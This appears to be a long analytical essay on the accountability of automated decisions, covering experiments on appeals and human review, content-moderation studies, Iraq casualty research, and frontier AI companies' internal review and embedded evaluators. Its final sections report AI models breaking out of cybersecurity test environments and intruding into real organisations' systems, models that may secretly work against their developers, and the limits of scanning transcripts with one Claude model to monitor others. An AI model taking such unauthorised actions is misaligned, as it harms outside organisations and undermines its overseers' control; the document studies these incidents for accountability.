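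Explanations improved participants' ratings of the information Kim had received. The right to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. Ratings of the procedure predicted participants' overall sense of fairness better than ratings of the information did. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did.

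Contestability raised scores on the measure partly because one of its seven questions was whether the decision could be corrected. But average ratings of how much say Kim had in the process, on a scale from −3 to 3, also rose.

| Kim's right to contest | Voice in the process | Influence over the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Same system reconsiders, with new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
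| New human reviewer decides | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Participants viewed the procedure very poorly without an appeal and somewhat less poorly with one. All the averages are below zero, so even with a right to contest, participants on the whole did not think that Kim had a voice or any influence.

An appeal helped in the bank experiment but not in the Facebook experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues. One possible reason is that the bank's appeal was only a line in a story, while participants in the Facebook study wrote appeals themselves. People may think better of a right to appeal when they read about it than when they use it. The bank experiment also asked more detailed questions about the procedure, which could have picked up an improvement that broader questions would miss.

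Participants did not consider a new human reviewer clearly better than the original system, except on ethical grounds. This is a little surprising because *Fair and Responsible AI* cites earlier research in which people found an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker heard it. Yet 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, and some wanted a human to make every final decision. Others valued the algorithm's speed and consistency. Adding human oversight slightly lowered ratings of how consistent and unbiased the process was.

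People may also want a human reviewer for reasons other than accuracy. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people see human reviewers as easier to influence, and so more likely to decide in their favour. In its online study, participants with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. A claimant's wish for a sympathetic reviewer is understandable, but it conflicts with the neutrality that, according to procedural justice theory, people also look for.

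Results from a bank may not apply to a government, because people who dislike their bank can usually leave it. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied the case of a city that uses an algorithm to detect illegal holiday rentals. They based the case on a system proposed in Amsterdam. They interviewed 21 people who rented out their properties and could be subject to such checks, then ran an experiment with 223 participants.

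This time, participants rated a human working with an algorithm as more able and more benevolent than an algorithm alone, and probably as having more integrity. Those who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker also considered the process fairer. It made no clear difference whether the algorithm followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities, or whether its data were public.

The reviewer's role may explain part of the conflict between the two studies. In the bank, the employee stepped in only when the algorithm was unsure. Yurrita and colleagues note that another experiment with a supervising human also found no benefit. But Nagtegaal's study of public employees found that simple decisions could seem fairer when a human used the algorithm's output as advice. People may give more credit to a human who decides with a machine's help than to one who only supervises it. The evidence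 is still thin, because the studies also differed in their settings and questions.

### Whether the results contradict procedural justice theory

The theory says that procedures matter but allows that outcomes do too, so it is compatible with both the large effect of agreement in the Facebook experiment and the smaller advantage of expert panels. The null result on appeals seems harder to reconcile with the theory, but Tyler's concept of voice is a chance to tell one's side before the decision, and these participants appealed afterwards and could not change anything.

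This defence makes the theory untestable if every appeal that fails to raise trust counts as a token appeal. A fair test has to measure whether people felt heard separately from whether they trusted the decision more. The appeals in the Facebook study did not increase participants' sense of control, which suggests that the procedure did not give them what the theory says they need. The result therefore does not contradict the theory, but it does contradict the belief that an organisation can make its decisions more acceptable by adding an appeal form.

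A more serious limitation is that hardly any participants had anything at stake. They read about Kim, looked at a stranger's post or considered a hypothetical dispute. A bystander does not feel the panic of a sudden debt or the relief of talking to a helpful official, so the experiments could overstate or understate the value of a good procedure. Gonçalves and colleagues warn against applying their results to people whose own posts a moderator has removed.

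Studying bystanders is reasonable because, as Pan and colleagues point out, most users never have a moderation dispute, and an institution's standing depends on the attitudes of the wider public. Their experiment is therefore useful for judging a platform's reputation, but much less useful for predicting whether someone who has lost a benefit would accept the agency's review. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) also found that people's ideas of a fair algorithm vary substantially between subjects and tasks, so results about Facebook posts may not apply to welfare.

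Most evidence from people who actually lost something comes from interviews and surveys, such as the interviews in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok*. In a study by Myers West, cited in *Fair and Responsible AI*, users complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no access to a human. These accounts fit the finding that a weak appeal does little for trust, but without a comparison group they cannot show how much a better appeal would help.

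### Why a bad outcome lowers trust

Researchers often use invented characters because people's own results strongly affect their judgment. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2020 experiment, online workers were told that an algorithm had examined their own work history and that they had passed or failed a qualification test. The bank study cites such research as evidence that people find a process fairer when it favours them, and it made Kim the loan applicant to reduce this effect. The drawback is that none of the study's participants lost anything themselves.

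Psychologists call this effect outcome favourability bias, but some of it is reasonable. Suppose a user thinks a platform's review is equally likely to be good, with errors in 5% of cases, or poor, with errors in 30%. The platform then removes a post that the user knows to be harmless. The user's estimate of the probability that the review is good should fall from 50% to 14%, because a poor review is six times as likely to make such a mistake (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) = 0.14). A correct decision would have raised it from 50% to only 58%. One obvious error can therefore reduce trust more than several correct decisions increase it, and a polite explanation does not reverse that loss.

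The calculation depends on the user being right about the post. People tend to judge their own conduct generously, and someone who fails a test may not know whether the algorithm made a mistake. The experiments do not show whether people lose trust because they reasonably infer that the system makes mistakes or because they dislike the outcome. To find out, researchers would need to know which decisions were wrong and check whether trust fell more after those than after correct but unwelcome ones.

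A field experiment could do this with real appeals, and *AppealMod* shows that such experiments are possible. Its system made Reddit users do more of the work of an appeal before a moderator became involved. Many dropped out, so moderators saw only 30% of the initial appeals, yet they granted about the same number as before. A welfare agency could similarly give a random half of its appellants a phone call with the reviewer, then ask everyone how they felt about the result. The call would be added to the usual procedure, so nobody would lose an existing right.

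If the call helped reviewers find more errors, the people who still lost would have weaker cases than those who lost in the other group. Comparing only the people who lost could then make the call look better or worse than it was. Independent experts could grade the strength of every case in advance, so that researchers could compare people who lost with equally weak cases.

### Trust that a procedure has not earned

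Higher trust is desirable only if the procedure deserves it. The clearest evidence that it may not comes from experiments on settings for controlling news feeds, reported in the doctoral dissertation *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020). The settings made users more satisfied whether or not they worked, so a company that measured only satisfaction could not have told working settings from fake ones.

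The same dissertation found that appeals did not improve perceptions, so gestures toward users do not always win them over. Users may never notice that a setting has changed nothing, because it seems to respond as soon as they move it. But if they appeal and their post is still missing, they know the appeal failed, even if they get no answer. Unearned trust is therefore probably a greater danger where people cannot easily check the result.

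People outside an agency often cannot see whether its internal review works. In the Facebook experiment, 42% of participants said that a group of moderators can be more trustworthy or impartial than one person, but outsiders cannot tell whether the group's members judge independently. Participants in the holiday-rental study gave the city credit for involving a human, though they never saw that person correct an error, so an agency could earn the same credit with a caseworker who approves every automated decision.

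Unearned trust can also harm the person affected, as in MacCoun's example of a plaintiff in an empty courtroom. A procedure that calms people without helping them may be worse than an openly bad one, because they see less reason to go to a lawyer or a journalist.

One way for organisations to guard against this is to plant errors in decisions and compare the share that reviewers correct with people's ratings of the procedure. Suppose one office corrects 80% of the errors and another 10%, and both send equally courteous letters. If people trust the two offices equally, they are responding to the letters rather than to the quality of the review. Publishing the correction rates would give people a better basis for judging, provided that someone outside the organisation had checked the figures.

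## What people do after an unexplained decision

Most of the opinion experiments asked people about decisions that had no consequences for them. Records from social media platforms and the Iraq war show what people did after real decisions, such as whether they broke a rule again or gave soldiers information about insurgents. Rule-breaking usually falls when a platform deletes a comment and warns its author, but hiding content without telling anyone has had almost no measurable effect. In Iraq, civilians gave less information after Coalition forces killed bystanders. Hardly any of this research isolates the effect of opacity, because people who got an explanation often differed in other ways from those who did not.

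Compliance is also an imperfect sign of legitimacy. Someone may stop posting, or stop claiming a benefit, because they fear the authority, not because they accept its decision.

### Deleting a comment or hiding it

Facebook's software scores each comment for how likely it is to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score is above one threshold, the software hides the comment, so readers see it only if they change a setting. If the score is above a higher threshold, the software deletes the comment and sends the author a warning.

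*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) uses these thresholds in place of a randomised experiment. A comment that scores just above the deletion threshold is nearly identical to one that scores just below it. If people whose comments scored just above it behave better afterwards than those whose comments scored just below, the deletion is probably the reason.

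The threshold does not fully determine which comments Facebook deletes, because user reports and other systems also play a part. The researchers therefore divided the change in later behaviour at the threshold by the change in the probability of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold raised that probability by 50 percentage points and later violations fell by 0.06 per author, the estimated effect of one deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

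The data covered 412 million comments by American adults in the summer of 2022. Among authors with no recent violations, having a comment deleted reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by about 0.12. Authors just below the threshold for deletion averaged 0.23, so deletion cut rule-breaking roughly in half. It also led authors to write 4.6 fewer comments, compared with an average of 13. After four weeks they were still breaking fewer rules, but the researchers could no longer detect a drop in how much they wrote. Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on rule-breaking or the number of comments written.

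The study shows that deletion with a warning works, but not how much of the effect comes from the warning. People whose comments were hidden got no warning, but deletion is also a harsher penalty and applies to comments with higher scores, so these differences could also contribute to the effect. The study also counts only the violations that Facebook caught, so someone who learned to word threats in ways Facebook missed would appear to have stopped making them.

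The other people in the conversation are a clearer case of enforcement without explanation, because they received no warning and saw no sign that a comment had disappeared. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, one deletion prevented about 0.9 later interventions against other participants' comments, probably because fewer people saw the threat and replied in kind. Enforcement can therefore increase rule-following even when nobody accepts the platform's authority or notices that it has acted.

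Human moderators can have a similar effect, though it is harder to prove because someone who posts a rude comment may be in a bad mood and behave better the next day regardless. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for civil argument. Volunteers there often took hours to remove a comment, and some commenters kept writing in the meantime. The researchers could therefore compare rule-breakers whose comments had been removed with those whose comments had not yet been removed.

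Removal reduced rule-breaking immediately afterwards, but there was no evidence that it made authors less toxic, more persuasive or more active. The moderators usually gave a reason and explained how to appeal, and a third removal within six months led to a ban. Grüning and Kamin (2025), in *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety*, suggest that removal may work only alongside steps like these. The results from Facebook and ChangeMyView fit this idea, but neither study tested removal without notice.

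### Secret filtering on Nextdoor

Two experiments on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, come closer to testing secrecy. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes both, each with 100,000 users. In 2022, the platform hid offensive comments from a random half of the users, but only after someone had reported them, so views of such comments fell by 12%. In the second trial, which began in November 2023, software scored posts as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%.

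Neither trial changed how often people visited Nextdoor, how much they read and wrote, or how often they posted offensive content. Grüning and Katsaros attribute this to opacity, since users cannot learn from a penalty they do not know about.

The trials did not directly test this explanation, though it is plausible. They randomised what members saw, not whether Nextdoor hid their own posts. Nextdoor could hide a post from the test group whichever group its author was in. The trials therefore show that seeing less offensive content did not make people post less of it, but not how authors respond when a platform secretly hides their posts. Grüning and Katsaros acknowledge that neither trial included a version with notice.

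The 95% reduction was also small in absolute terms. Without the filter, members in the second trial saw an average of 0.085 offensive posts in 60 days, or about one for every 12 people. Most members would never have seen one, so removing these posts could hardly change their behaviour. Members in the first trial saw more, about 2.4 offensive comments in a month, but the filter removed few of them.

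Hiding content had no effect on visits, so platforms can do it without losing users. This is good for platforms but less encouraging for accountability. Customers can sometimes discipline a company by leaving, but an author who does not know that Nextdoor hid their post has no reason to leave over it.

### Explanations on Reddit

Reddit allows a more direct comparison because its moderators explain only some removals. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts and found that users who got an explanation had lower odds of having another post removed. Explanations from people worked no better than those from bots.

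This study addresses opacity better than the Facebook study because it compares explained removals with unexplained ones. Its weakness is that moderators chose when to explain. They may have explained more often to newcomers who had made an honest mistake and would have improved anyway. Statistical controls can remove only the differences that researchers can measure.

Explanations may also work by teaching people the rules. Grüning and Kamin describe an experiment in which Reddit's science forum posted its rules at the top of discussions. More of the new comments followed the rules, and newcomers became more willing to take part, although nobody had received a penalty. Many rule-breakers seem to need this information. When Twitter surveyed users shortly after telling them they had broken a rule, a quarter were unsure whether the site had rules about behaviour or thought it had none. A third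 said they had thought their post was appropriate, and under 2% said they had wanted to harm someone.

If explanations work by teaching, a short factual message could reduce violations even if the user never gets a hearing or a fair review.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined what kind of message works best, using 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. The researchers counted users as compliant if those users neither sharply reduced their posting nor kept breaking rules. Compliance was about 8 percentage points higher after a message from a bot than after one from a shared moderator account, and 4.5 points higher than after one from an individual moderator. Users were most likely to sharply reduce their posting after a message from a shared account.

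Zhou and colleagues suggest that a shared account makes an appeal seem hopeless because it is neither clearly human nor clearly automated. If so, a notice from an anonymous review team may discourage people more than one that openly comes from software. But the researchers did not ask users what they thought. Bots also tend to handle easier cases: more than half of their messages concerned account problems, such as an account being too new, which can resolve with time. Still, the bots' advantage persisted across types of violation and was larger for harmful content than for formatting mistakes.

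Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially in serious cases, while messages that gave causal reasons were associated with fewer. This appears to conflict with the earlier Reddit study, in which longer explanations worked better. Moderators may write more when a user has behaved especially badly, which would make length look harmful. Every user in the newer data received some message, so the data can't be used to compare a long explanation with none.

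Public explanations also reach people who did nothing wrong. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared users who had commented in a discussion containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders went on to post more, but the quality of their posts did not improve significantly. The comparison group had not seen an unexplained removal, so the difference could come from witnessing enforcement or being in a lively discussion rather than from the explanation. The researchers also had to assume that everyone who commented had seen the explanation.

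### Does feeling fairly treated cause compliance?

Procedural justice theory predicts that fair treatment itself makes people more willing to comply, beyond any effect of learning the rules from an explanation.

In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues (2022) surveyed users whom Twitter had required to delete a post for hateful conduct, abuse or promoting self-harm. They asked the users how fair the process had been, then checked Twitter's records covering the next 90 days.

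Users who felt fairly treated were slightly less likely to break a rule again. The standardised coefficient was between −0.05 and −0.07. Since 22% of respondents broke another rule, a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived fairness went with a drop of roughly two to three percentage points in repeat offending. Past violations were a better predictor, and the whole model explained only 3% of the variation.

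The survey suggests that procedure matters more to people who have lost something than to bystanders. In the Facebook experiment by Pan and colleagues, agreement with the decision had by far the largest effect on legitimacy. Among the Twitter users surveyed, views on procedure, such as respect, voice and explanation, were more closely linked to overall fairness than agreement was. Part of this stronger link may be due to measurement, because the researchers asked seven questions about procedure and only one about agreement, and several questions usually measure an attitude more reliably than one. Only 5.6% of the people who saw the invitation started the survey, and they may have had unusually strong views.

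The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep make a more basic criticism in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, their review of research on policing. Most of the evidence is correlations between people's perceptions and their behaviour. Someone who respects rules in general may both rate the police as fair and obey the law, without either causing the other. Officers may also be more polite to people who cooperate, in which case compliance would cause the fair treatment.

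Both problems could arise on Twitter. A user who already intended to behave might rate the platform generously, and someone determined to keep insulting people would probably call any process unfair. Katsaros and colleagues controlled for past violations, which helps, but they acknowledge that their survey can establish only an association.

Defenders of the theory can point to similar results in many settings, from courts to workplaces, and to some experiments. Several of the same researchers had earlier worked with Facebook to send a message about the fairness of the platform's procedures to a random selection of users whose post had been removed. Those users broke fewer rules afterwards than users who got no message. Random assignment answers the objection that cooperative people just give better ratings.

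The experiment varied the message, not the procedure, so it is good evidence that telling people about a fair process can change their behaviour, but much weaker evidence that a fairer process would. A company could send the same message without improving its reviews. The message may also have worked by reminding users that Facebook was watching. Grüning and Kamin note that reminders of rules may be effective only if they make clear the consequences of breaking the rules, which would be ordinary deterrence.

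Nagin and Telep's criticism therefore still applies to the claim that fair treatment causes compliance. Testing that claim would require randomly giving some users a better procedure, such as a real chance to respond, and measuring how fair users found the procedure and what they did next. Katsaros and colleagues call for such experiments.

### Civilian deaths and cooperation in Iraq

Soldiers fighting an insurgency depend on local civilians to tell them who the insurgents are and where they hide their weapons. Civilians can punish either side by changing what they report. If they blame the soldiers for a death and stop giving them information, insurgents can attack more easily.

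In *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012), Condra and Shapiro used the dates and locations of violence in Iraq from 2004 to 2009 to test how civilian deaths affected later insurgent attacks. When Coalition forces killed civilians, insurgent attacks increased afterward. When insurgents killed civilians, attacks decreased, except in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. In their 2010 draft, they estimated that the effect lasted less than four weeks.

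The researchers looked at what happened in each place after civilians were killed there. Comparing violent districts with peaceful ones would have been misleading, because heavy fighting produces both civilian deaths and further attacks. The result held after they allowed for existing trends in violence. They reasoned that, once those trends are taken into account, whether a particular clash kills a bystander is largely a matter of chance. The result also held when they left out Baghdad.

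Shaver and Shapiro (2021), in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, examined cooperation more directly, using declassified records of tips to Coalition forces. Tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. Their method relies on the role of chance in whether a weapon harms civilians. Two similar shells can land on similar streets and only one kill a passer-by, so a later difference in tips is more likely to come from the death than from differences between the neighbourhoods.

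The changes in tips were modest. *The Military Cost of Civilian War Casualties* (Foreign Affairs, 2017) puts one change at about one additional tip, though a single tip can lead soldiers to a bomb. *Civilian Abuse and Wartime Informing*, by Wright, Condra and colleagues, likewise found that civilians in Afghanistan gave security forces more intelligence after insurgents harmed them.

These studies measure the effect of harm, not of secrecy about the military's internal review. Iraqis could often see or hear for themselves that soldiers had killed a neighbour, but they rarely learned anything about the review. Because this secrecy hardly changed from one incident to the next, it cannot explain why tips fell after some clashes and not others.

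Research on compensation more directly addresses what an authority can do after a mistake. Silverman (2020), in *Too Late to Apologize?*, studied 4,046 condolence payments by Coalition forces and found that the payments reduced later insurgent violence. Violence was also lower after the Coalition paid people it had detained, found innocent and released.

A payment combines money with some acknowledgement of what happened, so these results cannot show whether families were responding to the cash or to getting an answer. If commanders paid more readily where they already had good relations with residents, those relations could also explain some of the later calm.

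Limited evidence suggests that information can have an effect separate from that of harm. Condra and Shapiro (2014), in *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, report that telling people their country suffers more violence than its neighbours can reduce support for violent groups. But support is an opinion rather than an action, and the message concerned violence in general, not the result of a review.

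The Iraqi evidence gives commanders a practical reason to avoid civilian deaths and to respond well to them, at least where their soldiers need local help. That reason is much weaker in an air campaign. The families in Minab had no tips to withhold from the Americans, so their anger did little to hinder Central Command.

### Benefit claimants who stay away

People wrongly accused by a benefits office may never claim again. This is important but hard to detect in official records, where someone who gives up a benefit out of fear looks the same as someone who has found a better-paid job.

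The Dutch parents preferred a foundation to the government's website, and Robodebt appeals were rare. Both may be signs of avoidance, but neither shows how many people stopped claiming money they were entitled to.

The Dutch risk model could in principle provide a much better test. Researchers with access to the records could compare parents who scored just above the cut-off for a guaranteed manual check with parents just below it, and count how many in each group claimed childcare benefit the following year. The Facebook study compared comments in the same way.

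This would measure the overall effect of an unexplained check, which may not all come from the missing explanation, because a well-explained check can also delay a payment. To measure the effect of the missing explanation alone, an office would have to tell a random half of the selected families why it had chosen them.

### How large the effects are

| Study | Comparison | Behaviour afterwards | What else could explain it |
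|---|---|---|---|
| Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, Facebook | Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold | About half as many violations in the next week | Deletion and warning came together |
| Grüning and Katsaros, Nextdoor | Members with and without a filter on what they saw | No detectable change in offensive posting | Most members saw little offensive content to begin with |
| Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, Reddit | Explained and unexplained removals | Lower odds of another removal | Moderators chose when to explain |
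| Katsaros and colleagues, Twitter | Users who felt more and less fairly treated | Two to three percentage points less repeat offending | Cooperative users may give kinder ratings |
| Shaver and Shapiro, Iraq | Periods after more and fewer civilian deaths | Fewer tips after killings by government forces | The harm itself, since reviews were secret throughout |

A penalty had the largest effect on the platforms, and the link with perceived fairness was much smaller. A change in whether Facebook deletes a comment is not comparable to a change in a survey answer, so these results do not show that penalties matter more than fairness. But a platform that wants fewer violations can get much of the benefit from enforcement and a brief warning, so it has little reason to offer a proper appeal for the sake of compliance.

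None of these studies took people who had received the same decision and randomly gave only some of them the reason.

The Digital Services Act may have created a natural experiment, because users in many countries outside the European Union did not gain the same right to a statement of reasons. Researchers could compare how repeat violations changed inside and outside the EU after the law took effect. The comparison would work best on platforms that did not give everyone the new notices. It would still not separate the effect of explanations from the effect of the complaint systems the law also required.

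## Internal review at frontier AI companies

When a company releases a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, it exposes people everywhere to the risks of what the model may do or help others do. Unlike a welfare agency or a platform, the company does not address its decision to any of them. The companies judge these risks themselves. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began to admit outside evaluators to their offices, after both had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

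### Who decides whether a model is safe

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each follow their own written policy. The policies list dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards that a model with those capabilities needs. Each company tests its own models, decides whether they have reached a capability threshold, and judges whether its safeguards are good enough.

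Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the main role to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who report to the board. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves approval to the company's own governance bodies.

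OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes one such decision. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that it could release the model with stronger safeguards. The operators of these systems bear part of the risk if the safeguards fail, but OpenAI's framework gives them no say in the decision.

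In Grant and Keohane's terms, this is accountability by delegation. A board can be a demanding forum. OpenAI's board, for example, has a Safety and Security Committee that belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and is separate from the managers who want to release the product. But members of the public have no right to bring a case to it.

The companies publish a good deal about their decisions, including test results for new models and longer risk reports. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, adds a process for disclosing cases where a model behaved in ways the company did not intend. It came with six reports from the previous six months. The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides which cases qualify and could stop publishing them.

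In a report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the report and agreed with its conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and it had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

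METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. The public had therefore been exposed to the model for some time before anyone had adequate grounds for calling the risk very low. Anthropic planned to revise the report after the review, while most of the tribunal's Robodebt rulings had less effect. But METR could not have delayed the release, and the revision improved the argument for a decision Anthropic had already made.

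### The terms of embedded evaluation

Outside testers have worked with these companies for years on terms that left the companies in control. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts. Testers had to get written approval before publishing their work, and everything they discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offered to pay them, but payment never depended on a particular result.

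In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, soon made a similar promise. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto publication.

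OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Apollo Research will investigate whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it is more a consultant than a forum. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

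| Evaluator and company | Team or duration | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Similar to an employee's | Certain sensitive information | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether they mattered to the findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, records and staff | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions and missing answers affect the conclusions |
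| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

These terms are better than those of 2025, because the evaluators write their own conclusions and can tell readers when secrecy weakens those conclusions. But the companies choose the evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce staff. This lets OpenAI screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is sensible, but it also gives the company a say in which individuals review it.

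OpenAI's pilot also falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a release may well keep quiet.

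Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects readers from office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of something true, in which case Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes the fair view that the pilot is welcome because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but that it still does not meet the commitment Altman made.

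The companies also have some control over timing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles give a company time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. Security researchers commonly accept such delays because early publication can help attackers. But if the problem has already harmed someone, the delay also keeps that person from finding out.

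### What redaction did to METR's first report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report from inside Anthropic, appeared on 5 November. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

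METR disclosed this at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is more candid than the American military's casualty reports, which do not usually indicate how much evidence is missing. Readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they cannot check whether METR weighed the evidence well. That matters because METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

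METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR.

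METR has found fault with Anthropic despite their friendly relations, which answers part of this criticism. It criticized the February risk report, and one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. METR reports that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. The criticism that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can draw on the power of the state, whereas METR can only publish its findings, and only for as long as Anthropic gives it access. In Bovens's terms, METR can question and judge, but the only consequence it can impose is damage to Anthropic's reputation.

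Money could further weaken the evaluators' independence. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that the consulting firm would also embed evaluators, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also makes money helping businesses adopt AI, so it has a reason to want the public to consider AI safe. Anthropic will pay Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Meta's Oversight Board at least gets its money through a trust that Meta cannot revoke. Transluce avoids the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and office space.

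### The organisations whose systems Claude entered

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

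The tests were meant to run in a simulation, and the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access. However, a configuration error connected the test environments, which an outside partner had built, to the real internet. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs to find these cases.

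State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion. They could not have complained, secured their systems or warned their customers until Anthropic told them. Anthropic itself did not know until a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had entered outside systems in January, but the first search had missed the relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. Stan (2026) also notes this gap of about seven months in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The episode is good evidence for outside review, because preparing to show the files to METR led Anthropic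 to an error that its own search had missed.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

Finding known cases again tests the scan in the same way that planted errors could test an agency's reviewers, but four cases are too few to prove much. If the scan caught only half of all incidents, it would still have a 6% chance of catching all four (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). If it caught 80%, the chance would be 41%. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that the scan catches more than half of such incidents, but it could still be missing one in five. The reviewer was also a Claude model checking the conduct of other Claude models, so it may overlook some of the same problems they do.

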